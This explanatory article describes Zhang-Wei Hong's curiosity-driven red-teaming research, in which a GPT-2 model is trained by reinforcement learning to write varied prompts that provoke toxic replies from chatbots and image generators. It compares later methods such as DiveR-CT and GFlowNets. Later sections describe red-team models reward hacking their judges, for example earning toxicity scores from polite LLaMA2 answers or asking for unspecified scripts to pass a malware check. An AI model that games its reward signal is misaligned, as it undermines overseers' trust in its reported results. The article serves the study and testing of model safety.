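# Zhang-Wei Hong's curiosity-driven red-teaming and reinforcement learning research

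## Who Zhang-Wei Hong is and what problem he took up

Zhang-Wei Hong is a researcher in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. He works at the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and people in AI safety know him mainly for *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024). He and his colleagues trained one language model to write prompts that make another respond badly, and gave the first model a higher score when a prompt was unlike its earlier ones.

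Red-teaming means testing a model by searching for inputs that make it respond in unwanted ways, for example with insults or a stranger's phone number. The usual method was to hire people. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's manual effort, which gives some idea of the labour involved. They also found that models trained on human feedback got harder to break as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, so testers presumably spend longer finding each failure as models improve.

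A company could filter the model's output instead of searching for bad prompts, but Hong and his co-authors think this is usually impractical because the model may have to generate several answers before one passes, and perhaps none will. This uses extra computing power on every request. They would rather find the bad prompts before release and train the model not to give harmful answers to them, though this only helps with prompts somebody has found.

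### The red-team model that kept asking about invisibility

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model instead of people to write test prompts. Their procedure, developed mostly at DeepMind, has three steps. A red-team model writes a prompt, called a test case. The target model, which is the one being tested, replies. A classifier then estimates the probability that the reply is offensive. The procedure needs only the target model's replies, so it works without access to that model's internals. It also works for any harm that a program can score. Using a simple text-pattern search instead of the classifier, Perez and colleagues found phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies.

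Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and they tried four ways of producing questions for it:

- They asked an untrained copy of Gopher for a list of questions to put to someone, and sampled half a million. These drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, which still came to 18,444 failures.
- They put five of those questions into the request as examples, favouring the ones that had worked. The failure rate rose and the variety stayed about the same.
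- They fine-tuned the red-team model on the questions that had worked. The failure rate was similar to that of the example-based method, with less variety.
- They trained the red-team model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that grew with the classifier's estimate of offensiveness.

Reinforcement learning drew offensive replies far more often than the other methods did, at a rate above 40% in its most aggressive setting. But 78% of the questions in that setting contained the word "invisible". The red-team model had converged on variations of one question about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

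At that rate, half a million questions would produce over 200,000 failures, more than ten times as many as the untrained model's questions would. A developer who fixed the chatbot's answers about invisibility would have dealt with a large part of them but learned rather little about the rest of its behaviour. The developer also needs to know the method's coverage, meaning how much of the full range of failure-causing prompts it finds, and the failure rate alone is a poor guide to that.

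Perez and colleagues anticipated the problem and partly remedied it with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. With a stronger penalty, reinforcement learning produced questions about as difficult and as varied as 2,598 questions from paid human adversaries. So the narrowing is a matter of degree, and a designer can regain variety by accepting that the method will find fewer failures. Perez and colleagues recommended using several methods together, since none was best for both difficulty and variety, and they did not expect the procedure to find every failure. Hong wanted a single method that could find failures without sacrificing variety.

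### Why maximising reward narrows the search

The following reinforcement learning terms recur in all of Hong's work. A *policy* is the rule by which a learning agent chooses its actions. In a red-team model, the policy is the neural network itself, and its actions are the words it writes. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after acting. Here it is the toxicity classifier's score for the target model's reply, called the *task reward* because it measures what the designer wants. Training changes the policy to make high-reward actions more likely.

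Perez and colleagues used an algorithm called advantage actor-critic for this. Hong and colleagues used a closely related algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO samples a batch of outputs, scores them, and compares each score with the policy's expected average. It then makes the better-than-average outputs more likely and the others less likely. Unlike advantage actor-critic, PPO limits how far a single update can move the policy, because one lucky batch could otherwise ruin it. This keeps training stable, but the limit is measured from the policy just before each update, so many small steps can still produce a policy that writes the same question every time.

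Every such algorithm has to divide its trials between *exploitation* (repeating what has scored well) and *exploration* (trying things whose score is unknown). Perez and colleagues started from the objective of expected reward, which does not reward exploration.

A small example makes this concrete. Suppose two test cases, A and B, each earn a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The policy currently writes A 10% of the time and B 1% of the time, so its average reward is 0.11. In the simplest form of the training rule, the push towards an output equals its probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward beats the average:

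- for A, 0.10 × (1 − 0.11) = 0.089
- for B, 0.01 × (1 − 0.11) = 0.0089

The update reinforces A ten times as much as B, though both are equally good, only because the policy happened to be writing A more often. The gap widens with each update. The objective doesn't correct it, because a policy that writes only A earns the same maximum as one that splits its output evenly between the two. This narrowing of a model's output to a few high-scoring answers is called *collapse*.

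The remedy Perez and colleagues chose, the KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions), charges the policy for drifting from a reference model. It does two jobs, keeping the prompts close to natural language and slowing collapse. Its effect on variety has a limit that the mathematics shows quite clearly. If β is the weight on the penalty, the best possible policy writes each test case x with probability

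π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β)

where π_ref(x) is the reference model's probability of writing x and R(x) is the reward. For A and B the exponential factor is the same. If the reference model writes A ten times as often as B, so will the trained one. The penalty preserves whatever variety the reference model had and adds no reason to go looking for B. Raising β brings the policy closer to the reference model, which may be bad at red-teaming; lowering β lets small differences in reward dominate. With β at 0.1, a test case that scores 0.9 gains a factor of about 20 over one that scores 0.6.

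Hong and colleagues offer much the same diagnosis in words. They conjecture that maximising reward pushes the policy to repeat itself, and that neither the task reward nor the KL penalty encourages it to produce anything new. They also tried making the policy more random, for instance by sampling less probable words, but this hardly improved coverage in their experiments. A policy can choose very randomly among a few dissimilar prompts and still never produce any others.

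So they added a *novelty reward*, also called intrinsic reward or curiosity, which is a score for doing something unlike what was done before. In the example, each repetition of A lowers its novelty reward, until B has a higher total reward with the same toxicity score. After enough repetitions of B, a third prompt has a higher total than either. Because the prompt with the highest reward keeps changing, the policy has no single prompt to settle on.

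How well this works depends on how "unlike" is defined, since two prompts can request the same thing in entirely different words. In a November 2022 article on one of Hong's earlier projects, MIT News reported that no one really knows the right way to define curiosity mathematically. The red-teaming paper measures similarity in both wording and meaning, but its method misses whatever those two measures miss.

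### From attacking game-players to MIT

Hong worked on reinforcement learning before he turned to language models. His CV lists a bachelor's degree in computer science (2014–2017) and a master's under Chun-Yi Lee (2017–2018), both at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan. While still a student, he was second author, behind Yen-Chen Lin, of the 2017 paper *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. It showed that small changes to the screen images could make a trained game-playing agent fail, even if the attacker stepped in at only a few well-chosen moments. Both this kind of attack and red-teaming involve finding inputs that make a trained network misbehave.

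He spent the summer of 2018 as a visiting researcher with Jan Peters at TU Darmstadt in Germany, and the summer of 2019 as an intern at Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company. Between those summers, he published a paper on "diversity-driven exploration" at the NeurIPS conference, so he was working on rewarding an agent for being different well before anyone applied the idea to chatbots.

In September 2020 he moved to MIT for a doctorate in Pulkit Agrawal's group, the Improbable AI Lab. In *From MIT to IBM, expediting AI and quantum deployment*, Hinkel (2026) traces Hong's interest in the field to DeepMind's system that learned Atari games from raw screen pixels. One of his test beds at MIT was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game known for requiring a player to do a lot before scoring any points. An agent that only repeats rewarded actions makes no progress in it, because none of its early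 actions earn a reward.

During his doctorate, Hong interned remotely for Microsoft Research in Montreal in the summer of 2022, and his papers on learning from recorded data followed in 2023. He interned at the MIT-IBM lab in the summer of 2023, and the red-teaming paper, which he wrote with two of that lab's researchers among his co-authors, appeared at the ICLR conference the next spring. He joined the lab as a research scientist in January 2025, when it was called the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* (MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, 2026) announced the new name in April 2026, along with a wider remit that includes quantum computing.

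Red-teaming is a small part of Hong's published work. His ML Anthology bibliography page, *Hong, Zhang-Wei*, lists 32 publications, three of which have red-teaming in the title: two versions of the curiosity paper and a workshop paper on robots that follow language instructions.

### The thesis: hints, data and diversity

Hong's doctoral thesis, *Generative Discovery via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), treats red-teaming as one case of *discovery*, a search by trial and error for solutions nobody has yet. Other cases include finding new catalysts and better ways for a robot to walk. The thesis takes up three obstacles to discovery.

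One is misleading hints. In many problems the reward is zero until the agent finds a solution, so it learns nothing from most trials. Designers therefore add hints, which is called reward shaping. A robot in a maze might earn points for reducing its straight-line distance to the exit. If that line leads into a dead end, the robot can learn to stay there and do worse than it would have without the hint. Hong proposes a framework that can be added to any standard algorithm and is meant to ensure that hints improve the solution instead of harming it.

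Poor data is another obstacle. When trials are slow or expensive, as in materials research or robotics, it makes sense to learn from a fixed set of recorded experience, which is called offline reinforcement learning. If most of the recorded attempts are mediocre, an algorithm that weights them all equally will tend towards mediocre behaviour. Hong gives the rare good attempts more weight, and reports policies far better than anything in the record.

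The part on red-teaming is titled "Safety via Diversity". Standard algorithms look for a single best solution, but a red team wants several effective prompts that differ from one another, just as a drug developer wants several good candidates with distinct properties. Hong also reports that rewarding diversity made the prompts more successful at triggering bad output.

In each part, a standard algorithm optimises what it is given but falls short of what the designer wanted. The parts are also connected, because a novelty reward is a kind of hint, an extra score the designer adds to help the algorithm, and a misleading hint can do harm. Hong already knew this from his 2022 work on video games with Eric Chen, which dealt with curiosity that distracts an agent from winning.

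Hong seems to have come to AI safety through exploration research. On his homepage, he groups his main papers under two challenges, learning from sparse feedback and generating diverse solutions. He lists seven papers under the first and only the red-teaming paper under the second, for which he gives drug discovery and AI safety as example applications.

His work has broadened further since his doctorate. In 2025 he co-authored *Satori* and *RL Tango*, both on using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, and in 2026 *BOAD*, on assembling teams of software-writing agents. His work on materials includes a robotic platform for finding electrocatalysts, published in *Nature* in 2025, and a method for training language models to propose stable compounds.

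### What he has said in public

Hong made his clearest statement about safety testing in April 2024, in MIT's *A faster, better way to prevent an AI chatbot from giving toxic responses*. He said that every large language model has to go through a very long period of red-teaming, which is "not going to be sustainable" if developers want to update models in rapidly changing environments. He offered his method as a faster and more effective form of quality assurance. Agrawal likewise argued that people cannot check thousands of frequently updated models by hand. Both arguments concern the speed and labor of testing, and neither man claimed that an automated search could certify a model as safe.

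By September 2026 he had turned to models that go on learning after release. He told Hinkel that he was still "very excited about curiosity-driven exploration" and described a framework he hopes to build in which a model updates its own weights while in use. If that succeeds, tests done before release will go out of date faster than they do now, which will strengthen his 2024 argument for quick, repeatable red-teaming, though he did not draw that connection in the interview. His public record is technical, and he takes no position in it on the wider risks of AI or on how governments should regulate it.

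## How to train a red-team model to seek new prompts

Hong and colleagues kept Perez and colleagues' basic loop but changed the score. Their red-team model was the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 137 million parameters, about 1/2,000 as many as Gopher.

### One round of training

A round goes like this:

1. The program samples some seed text, because a language model needs something to continue. In the simplest tests the seed was the first four words of a film review. In the tests on chatbots it was a numbered list of three ordinary instructions from a public dataset, with a blank fourth entry.
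2. The red-team model continues the seed, by up to 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a review and up to 20 for an instruction. With reviews, the test case is the seed plus the continuation. With chatbots, it is the fourth instruction alone.
3. The target model replies.
4. A toxicity classifier gives the probability, between 0 and 1, that the reply is toxic.
5. The program adds several other terms to that probability and saves the test case in a record of everything the red-team model has written so far.
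6. After 128 test cases, PPO uses the totals to update the policy.

The seeds are ordinary text, so anything hostile in a test case usually has to come from the red-team model. Perez and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on questions that had already worked, while Hong and colleagues started from plain GPT-2. Starting from plain GPT-2 makes exploration more important, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen prompts that the model already writes occasionally. The starting point made a large difference in *No Offense Taken* (2023), a small-scale repeat of the earlier methods. Reinforcement learning drew offensive replies 69% of the time when it began from a model fine-tuned on few-shot questions, which a model writes after seeing examples, but 4% of the time when it began from one fine-tuned on zero-shot questions, which a model writes without examples.

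### The objective, term by term

Write z for the seed, x for the test case, y for the reply, π for the red-team model's policy and π_ref for the original GPT-2. Training maximises the average value of

R(y) + G(x) − β log[π(x|z) / π_ref(x|z)] − λ_E log π(x|z) + λ_1 B_1(x) + λ_2 B_2(x)

The terms are:

- R(y), the toxicity classifier's score for the reply.
- G(x), the gibberish penalty, which is minus the probability that the test case is nonsense, according to a public gibberish detector. Hong and colleagues used it only for the instruction tests. Without it, a novelty reward would favour random strings, since they resemble nothing that came before.
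- The KL penalty, with weight β = 0.001 and the original GPT-2 as the reference model.
- The entropy bonus, with weight λ_E = 0.01, which pays more for test cases that the policy itself rarely writes. A test case that it writes one time in a thousand earns about 0.07, and one that it writes every time earns nothing.
- B_1 and B_2, the two novelty rewards, each with weight 1.0. One covers wording and the other meaning.

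The KL penalty and the entropy bonus partly work against each other. The penalty holds the policy to GPT-2's habits, while the bonus pushes it towards writing everything equally often. If these were the only additions to the toxicity score, the best possible policy would be

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x)^(β/(β+λ_E)) · exp(R(x)/(β+λ_E))

With the weights above, the exponent on π_ref is 1/11. The KL penalty alone kept the ratio between the equally toxic test cases A and B at 10 to 1, and adding the entropy bonus lowers it to about 1.2 to 1.

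The tie has to be exact, because by the same formula a lead of 0.05 in toxicity multiplies a test case's probability by about 94, and a classifier can easily give two equally nasty replies scores that far apart. The entropy bonus also doesn't reward the policy for B being new, whereas the novelty rewards do, because they depend on the record of past test cases.

### Measuring novelty in wording and in meaning

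The wording reward uses SelfBLEU. BLEU is a machine translation score that counts how many short word sequences in a sentence also occur in a set of reference sentences. SelfBLEU uses BLEU to compare each text in a collection with the rest. Here the references are all the test cases so far.

If the new prompt is "What do cats eat at night" and the record contains only "What do cats drink at night", three of the new prompt's five two-word sequences and one of its four three-word sequences also appear in the record. SelfBLEU combines counts like these for sequences of several lengths. The novelty reward is the negative of this score, so more overlap means a lower reward.

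A question about what a kitten has for supper would share almost no sequences with either sentence, though it asks much the same thing. The other novelty reward is there to catch this. A sentence-embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, φ(x), such that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two sentences is

cos(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x′)‖)

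Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists of numbers representing two sentences point in the same direction and near 0 when the sentences are mostly unrelated. The reward is again the negative of the similarity to past test cases.

Hong and colleagues write both novelty rewards as sums, but a sum over all past prompts would soon outweigh the other rewards. With 40,000 past prompts and a typical similarity of 0.2, the sum would be −8,000, while the toxicity score can't exceed 1. In their appendix, they treat each term as bounded between 0 and 1, which fits an average. In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) also describe the meaning reward as an average over all past prompts.

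Zhao and colleagues point out that averaging makes the reward less responsive as the record grows. Suppose the record holds 40,000 prompts and the policy finds one that resembles none of them. Repeating it 128 times raises its average similarity by only about 0.003, so the meaning reward barely falls. SelfBLEU handles this case better because it counts a word sequence as old if any past prompt contains it, so an exact copy immediately gets the worst possible score. But a policy that keeps rewording one unusual request could avoid a penalty from either measure for some time. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the prompts from curiosity-trained models by meaning, the runs drifted mostly in one direction instead of spreading out.

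The wording measure, SelfBLEU, also takes longer to compute as the record of old prompts grows. In *RedRFT*, a benchmark that reimplements several of these methods on shared code, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) found it too slow with the full record, so they compared each new prompt with a random sample of at most 768 old ones.

### A worked example, and why the weights matter

Here are three invented test cases, scored without the KL, entropy and gibberish terms. The first is a repeat from a collapsed policy, so it resembles nearly everything in the record. The last four columns give the total score for different weights on the novelty rewards.

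| Test case | Toxicity | Similarity in wording | Similarity in meaning | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 1.0 | Weight 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated, toxic | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.33 | −1.0 | −2.9 |
| New, toxic | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| New, harmless | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.1 | −0.25 |

At the published weight of 1.0, the repeated toxic prompt scores 0.9 − 0.95 − 0.95 = −1.0 and the new, less toxic one scores 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1. The policy therefore shifts from the repeated prompt to the new one, as intended. But the harmless prompt, at −0.1, also scores higher than the repeated one. In a batch of just these three, the average score is −0.33, so an update would make the harmless prompt more likely too.

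That may be tolerable, since a developer has no use for another copy of a known failure. But the order changes easily. At 0.1, the repeated prompt ranks first and the policy collapses as before. Between roughly 0.2 and 0.5, the order is the one most people would choose, with new toxic prompts first, repeated toxic prompts second and harmless prompts last. Above about 1.6, the harmless prompt ranks first, and the policy gets the most reward by writing novel prompts that provoke nothing toxic.

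Real similarities differ from these invented ones, so the example doesn't show that 1.0 is too high. Of the weights that Hong and colleagues tried in the film-review task, 1.0 worked best for both novelty rewards. They suggest this is because the novelty rewards and the toxicity score cover ranges of the same size. They then used the same weights in every experiment, but they list weight tuning as a limitation because novelty can dominate training and the right weight may depend on the model or task. They suggest Hong's earlier algorithm, EIPO, as a possible fix.

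Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that the worry is justified. They varied the weight on toxicity instead, which changes the same balance. The curiosity-trained model's test cases succeeded 87% of the time with a toxicity weight of 1.0, 69% at 0.4 and 44% at 0.3. They also found that the default weights gave a much lower success rate against Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models, which are harder to provoke. Researchers were still working on the balance in March 2026, when *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) proposed splitting the job into two stages.

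The toxicity score can be replaced by another measure, since the method needs only a number for each reply. MIT reported in 2024 that the researchers wanted to try a large language model as the classifier. A company could then train the classifier on a policy document and search for replies that breach it.

### Tests against other methods

Hong and colleagues compared their method with four others. Two were zero-shot and few-shot prompting, which Perez and colleagues had used and which involve no training. A third was plain reinforcement learning, which used the toxicity score and the KL penalty, plus the gibberish penalty in the instruction tests.

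The fourth baseline, RL+TDiv, comes from *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023). When they trained a red-team model without any reward for variety, it collapsed in the same way, writing prompts that consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", none of which drew a toxic reply. With a reward for variety, 31% of replies were toxic. That reward measured how far apart the prompts in a batch were in the target model's internal representation. Hong and colleagues describe it as a reward for varied responses, and Zheng and colleagues implemented it that way too, noting that the original paper gives no formal definition. The baseline may therefore differ somewhat from what Casper and colleagues ran.

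Hong and colleagues measured the share of all test cases whose replies exceeded a toxicity threshold, and the variety among those successful test cases. They measured variety on 100 random subsets of 100 successes each, so that having more successes would not by itself raise or lower a method's variety score.

| Target | Test cases | Toxic replies | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continuing film reviews | 100,000 | About equal across the trained methods | Curiosity highest |
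| GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, following instructions | 40,000 | Curiosity highest | Curiosity highest |
| Vicuna-7B and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 120,000 | Comparable, with RL+TDiv ahead | Curiosity highest |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator | 10,000 | Comparable to plain reinforcement learning | Curiosity highest |

For the image generator, a classifier for sexual or otherwise unsuitable images replaced the toxicity classifier. RL+TDiv doesn't appear in that comparison because it needs text responses.

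The gap between methods was largest with Vicuna and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The curiosity-trained model wrote about 50,000 different prompts whose replies scored above 0.9 for toxicity, while Hong and colleagues report around 500 for the other methods. RL+TDiv had a higher share of toxic replies, but most of its prompts were exact copies of one another. The results of plain reinforcement learning depended heavily on the random seed. Four otherwise identical runs against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 different prompts whose replies scored above 0.9. Two of the runs provoked toxic replies with little variety, and the other two wrote varied prompts that rarely worked.

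The 50,000 figure counts prompts as different even if only one word has changed. Some of the successful prompts for Dolly were also unfinished sentences, which Dolly tends to complete even though its developers had trained it to follow instructions. This is a real weakness in Dolly, but we can't infer much about other chatbots from it.

RL+TDiv rewards varied responses but not varied prompts. Against Dolly, its red-team model repeatedly asked nearly the same question and got different answers. Hong and colleagues think this happened because RL+TDiv compares responses only within the current batch, so the model can return to old ones without penalty. Their own method also produced more varied responses, although its objective doesn't reward them.

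A more general objection is that the curiosity method is rewarded using SelfBLEU and embedding similarity, which are also used to test variety, so it should do well on that test. Zhao and colleagues help address this objection by repeating the comparison with additional measures. They used GPT2-alpaca as both the red-team model and the target, and each run produced 512,000 test cases.

| Method | Successful test cases | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct three-word sequences, as a share of all |
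|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Curiosity | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The curiosity method still has a large lead in the last column, which was not part of the reward, so the gain in variety seems real. The evidence that curiosity also finds more failures is weaker. Hong and colleagues found more on GPT2-alpaca and Dolly, and suggested that better exploration helps because effective instructions are hard to find. Zhao and colleagues found about the same success rate with and without curiosity on GPT2-alpaca, but they ran more than ten times as many test cases, and plain reinforcement learning may do as well when it has enough of them.

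Some of the curiosity-trained prompts that Zhao and colleagues print are odd chains of hyphenated or run-together words. This is probably because SelfBLEU counts a new compound as a new word, so joining words together is an easy way to make a prompt look original. The gibberish detector evidently missed some of these prompts.

All of these language models are old, and most are small. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Dolly, Vicuna and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from 2023. The success rates and prompt counts don't indicate how often a 2026 chatbot would fail. The comparison between methods is more likely to hold for newer models, because the red-team model's objective causes the collapse, not the target.

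### Why the simpler remedies fell short

The novelty rewards make the method slower and add weights to tune. Hong and colleagues used the film-review task to check whether something simpler would be enough, changing one thing at a time.

A heavier KL penalty is the obvious way to get more varied prompts, and it had worked reasonably well for Perez and colleagues. They gave the penalty 30 to 40% of the weight in their training loss, while the plain reinforcement learning baseline used only 0.001. The two numbers are on different scales, but the baseline looks more prone to collapse than the original, which bears on whether its comparison with the curiosity method was fair. Hong and colleagues tried several weights and found that heavier penalties produced more variety but fewer toxic replies, and that no setting matched the curiosity method on both.

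An even simpler way to get more varied prompts is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes a model pick less probable words more often. Plain reinforcement learning produced more varied prompts at a temperature of 2.0 than at the usual 0.7, but they were still much less varied than those from the curiosity method.

Next they added the new terms separately. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased toxicity and variety of meaning, but not variety of wording. Raising its weight to 1.0 sharply reduced the share of toxic replies. The SelfBLEU reward alone increased both kinds of variety, which is a little surprising for a measure that only compares words. Presumably a model that can't reuse its old phrases sometimes ends up on other subjects. The gains were roughly additive, and combining all three terms gave the most variety with about the same toxicity.

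Hong and colleagues explain the pattern by the fact that only the novelty rewards depend on what the policy wrote much earlier in training, such as a thousand updates ago. Temperature, entropy and the KL penalty all depend on the current policy.

The KL penalty may be the least important part. Zheng and colleagues trained the curiosity method against small GPT-2 targets with the penalty, at the same weight of 0.001, and without it. Removing it made little difference as long as they kept LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model fixed. Removing both made the results much worse. They conclude that both are necessary, but their results for the curiosity method fit a simpler explanation, that LoRA alone keeps the model close enough to ordinary English.

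## How to check the failures found, and how later methods compare

Hong and colleagues counted a failure whenever a classifier scored a reply as toxic, so their results depend on the classifier's accuracy. This matters most for the curiosity paper's best-known result, the discovery of 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from LLaMA2-7b-chat. Meta had trained that model on human preferences to avoid toxic answers and reported no toxic replies on a standard set of prompts. Hong and colleagues found the 196 prompts using the same small GPT-2 as their red-team model, and concluded that the training methods of the time were not enough to make language models safe.

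### The toxic replies from LLaMA2

Hong and colleagues print 14 of the 196 exchanges, and most people would not call the replies toxic. Asked how to find out whether a cat is a good friend, LLaMA2 answered that cats cannot be friends with humans because they are not sentient, and the classifier gave that reply a 0.99 probability of being toxic. It gave 0.91 to a reply that dogs and cats cannot live in the same house. Thirteen of the 14 replies politely state that the question makes no sense or assumes something impossible. One or two are arguably demeaning, such as the claim that a Chinese cook has no personal life. The rest are plainly wrong, and a developer would want to know about them, but as factual errors rather than toxic replies.

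The setup probably encouraged these replies. Hong and colleagues gave LLaMA2 a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) telling it to explain itself whenever a question made no sense or was "not factually coherent". Ten of the 14 replies repeat that wording almost exactly. GPT-2 writes many slightly garbled questions, so the instruction would have applied often.

The high scores are harder to explain. For this experiment, Hong and colleagues used a classifier trained on ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of implicit hate speech. Such speech often denies that a group of people has ordinary human abilities. A statement that cats lack the intelligence for friendship, or that children cannot support their parents, has the same form. The red-team model may therefore have found a way to earn high scores that has little to do with toxicity, a problem researchers call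 reward hacking. The 14 exchanges are a selection, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the 196 have this problem.

### Checking the classifier against other judges

Hong and colleagues anticipated the objection that a red-team model could learn the quirks of its classifier. Their main classifier's scores had correlations of 0.95 and 0.92 with those of two other classifiers, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also asked GPT-4 to label 3,000 replies from each red-teaming method and reported an F1 score of 0.81. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's flags that are correct with the share of replies it should flag that it does flag.

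All of these checks used replies from Dolly, which are often openly sexual or insulting. Classifiers that agree on such text can still disagree about a polite remark on cats, so the checks provide little evidence about the LLaMA2 result.

The GPT-4 comparison is also weaker than the F1 score suggests. These are the published shares of replies:

| | Classifier: not toxic | Classifier: toxic |
|---|---|---|
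| GPT-4: not toxic | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4: toxic | 3.6% | 23.6% |

F1 applies to one label at a time. The reported 0.81 is the score for "not toxic". For "toxic", the label that matters in red-teaming, the same table gives

2 × 23.6 / (2 × 23.6 + 20.9 + 3.6) = 0.66

The two judges agreed on about 76% of replies. They would have agreed on about 53% by chance, given how often each answered "toxic".

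If the table is labelled correctly, GPT-4 rejected 47% of the classifier's toxic verdicts, so the failure counts are too high. But the precision and recall that Hong and colleagues report fit the table only if they swapped something, possibly its row and column labels. If they swapped those labels, the classifier missed 47% of the replies that GPT-4 considered toxic, and the counts are too low. This reading is plausible because they told GPT-4 to count anything sexual, scary or impolite as toxic, which is much broader than hate speech.

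Other researchers have had similar trouble with their judges. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) report that toxicity classifiers can give nonsense a score of 0.2 or 0.3. When they trained without a rule against nonsense, the red-team model settled on writing nonsense and found no successful attacks. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) describe early runs that tried to get a target model to write malware. Their judge program checked only whether the reply contained code. The red-team model learned to ask for an unspecified script, which earned the reward whether or not the code was harmful.

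A developer can guard against this by scoring the final prompts with a judge that wasn't used in training, and by having people read a random sample of the replies. For LLaMA2, reading 14 replies is enough to raise the doubt.

### The comparison with human testers

Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people, all authors or colleagues, to spend five minutes each trying to provoke LLaMA2. Together they wrote 100 prompts, and none drew a reply that the classifier scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues took this as a sign that automatic red-teaming can find failures that people overlook.

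The sample is too small to support that. Hong and colleagues kept the setup of their earlier instruction tests, so the red-team model probably wrote about 40,000 test cases. If it did, 196 successes amount to a hit rate of 0.49%. A person with exactly the same hit rate would fail on all of 100 attempts with probability

(1 − 0.0049)^100 = 0.61

For testers as good as the red-team model, the most likely outcome was the one Hong and colleagues observed. Such testers would have to fail about 600 times in a row before the probability of doing so by chance fell below 5%.

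The testers and the red-team model also had slightly different objectives. The testers were trying to get toxic answers, so they had no reason to ask about friendship with cats. The red-team model was trained to get a high score from the classifier by any means.

### Other ways to get variety

Hong and colleagues give novelty a fixed weight in the reward. Later methods mostly keep the basic loop of red-team model, target and judge, but change how they obtain variety.

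Zhao and colleagues' *DiveR-CT* replaces some of the fixed weights with constraints. In Zheng and colleagues' implementation, the designer sets a limit on how much gibberish the red-team policy may write. Training raises the weight on the gibberish penalty while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. The designer no longer has to guess the weight, and the policy gains little by making its prompts more readable than necessary. *DiveR-CT* also compares each prompt with its nearest neighbours in the record instead of the average of the whole record, so a policy that repeats a prompt it has just found loses its novelty reward almost immediately.

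*CALM* (2025), which has the same first author as *RedRFT*, gives a novelty reward after every word instead of one at the end of the prompt. The reward for a partial prompt s is

1 / (ρ(s) · d(s))

where ρ(s) measures how common s is in the whole record and d(s) how common it is in the current policy's output. A beginning that is rare in both earns the most. The policy therefore gets credit for the particular word that took it somewhere new, whereas a single score at the end leaves it to work out which word that was.

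*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) needs no training. It sets up a grid of topics and styles of attack, and uses an existing language model to search for good prompts to fill each cell. The grid shows a developer which categories the search has covered, but the search can't find a kind of failure that nobody put in the grid.

The biggest departure is to stop maximising reward. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) instead learns to generate each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so two equally toxic prompts should come up equally often, whatever the initial policy. Small differences in score also matter less. Under the KL penalty with β at 0.1, scoring 0.9 rather than 0.6 multiplied a prompt's relative likelihood by about 20, while proportional sampling makes the higher-scoring prompt only 1.5 times as likely.

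Lee, Kim and colleagues first applied GFlowNets to red-teaming in 2024. Their training minimises

[log Z + log π(x) − log R(x)]²

where Z is the total reward of all possible prompts. Nobody can add up that total, so the program has to learn an estimate of Z as it goes, and a bad estimate can make training unstable or cause the collapse that the method is supposed to avoid. Kwon and colleagues remove Z by comparing prompts in pairs:

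[log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]²

If A and B are equally toxic and the policy generates A ten times as often, the first logarithm is 2.3 and the second is 0, so the loss is 5.3. The loss reaches zero only when the policy generates both equally often, a correction that plain reward maximisation lacks.

Kwon and colleagues make two further changes. They ignore pairs whose rewards are nearly the same, because the difference may be noise. They also give no reward to a prompt whose seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average, which excludes nonsense without pulling every prompt towards the reference model. This filter accounted for much of the improvement in their ablation, where the older GFlowNet found 14 distinct successful attacks with a KL-style penalty and 67 with the filter. Adding the pairwise comparison raised the number to 108, but subtracting the batch average, a simpler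 way to remove Z, did about as well, with 106.

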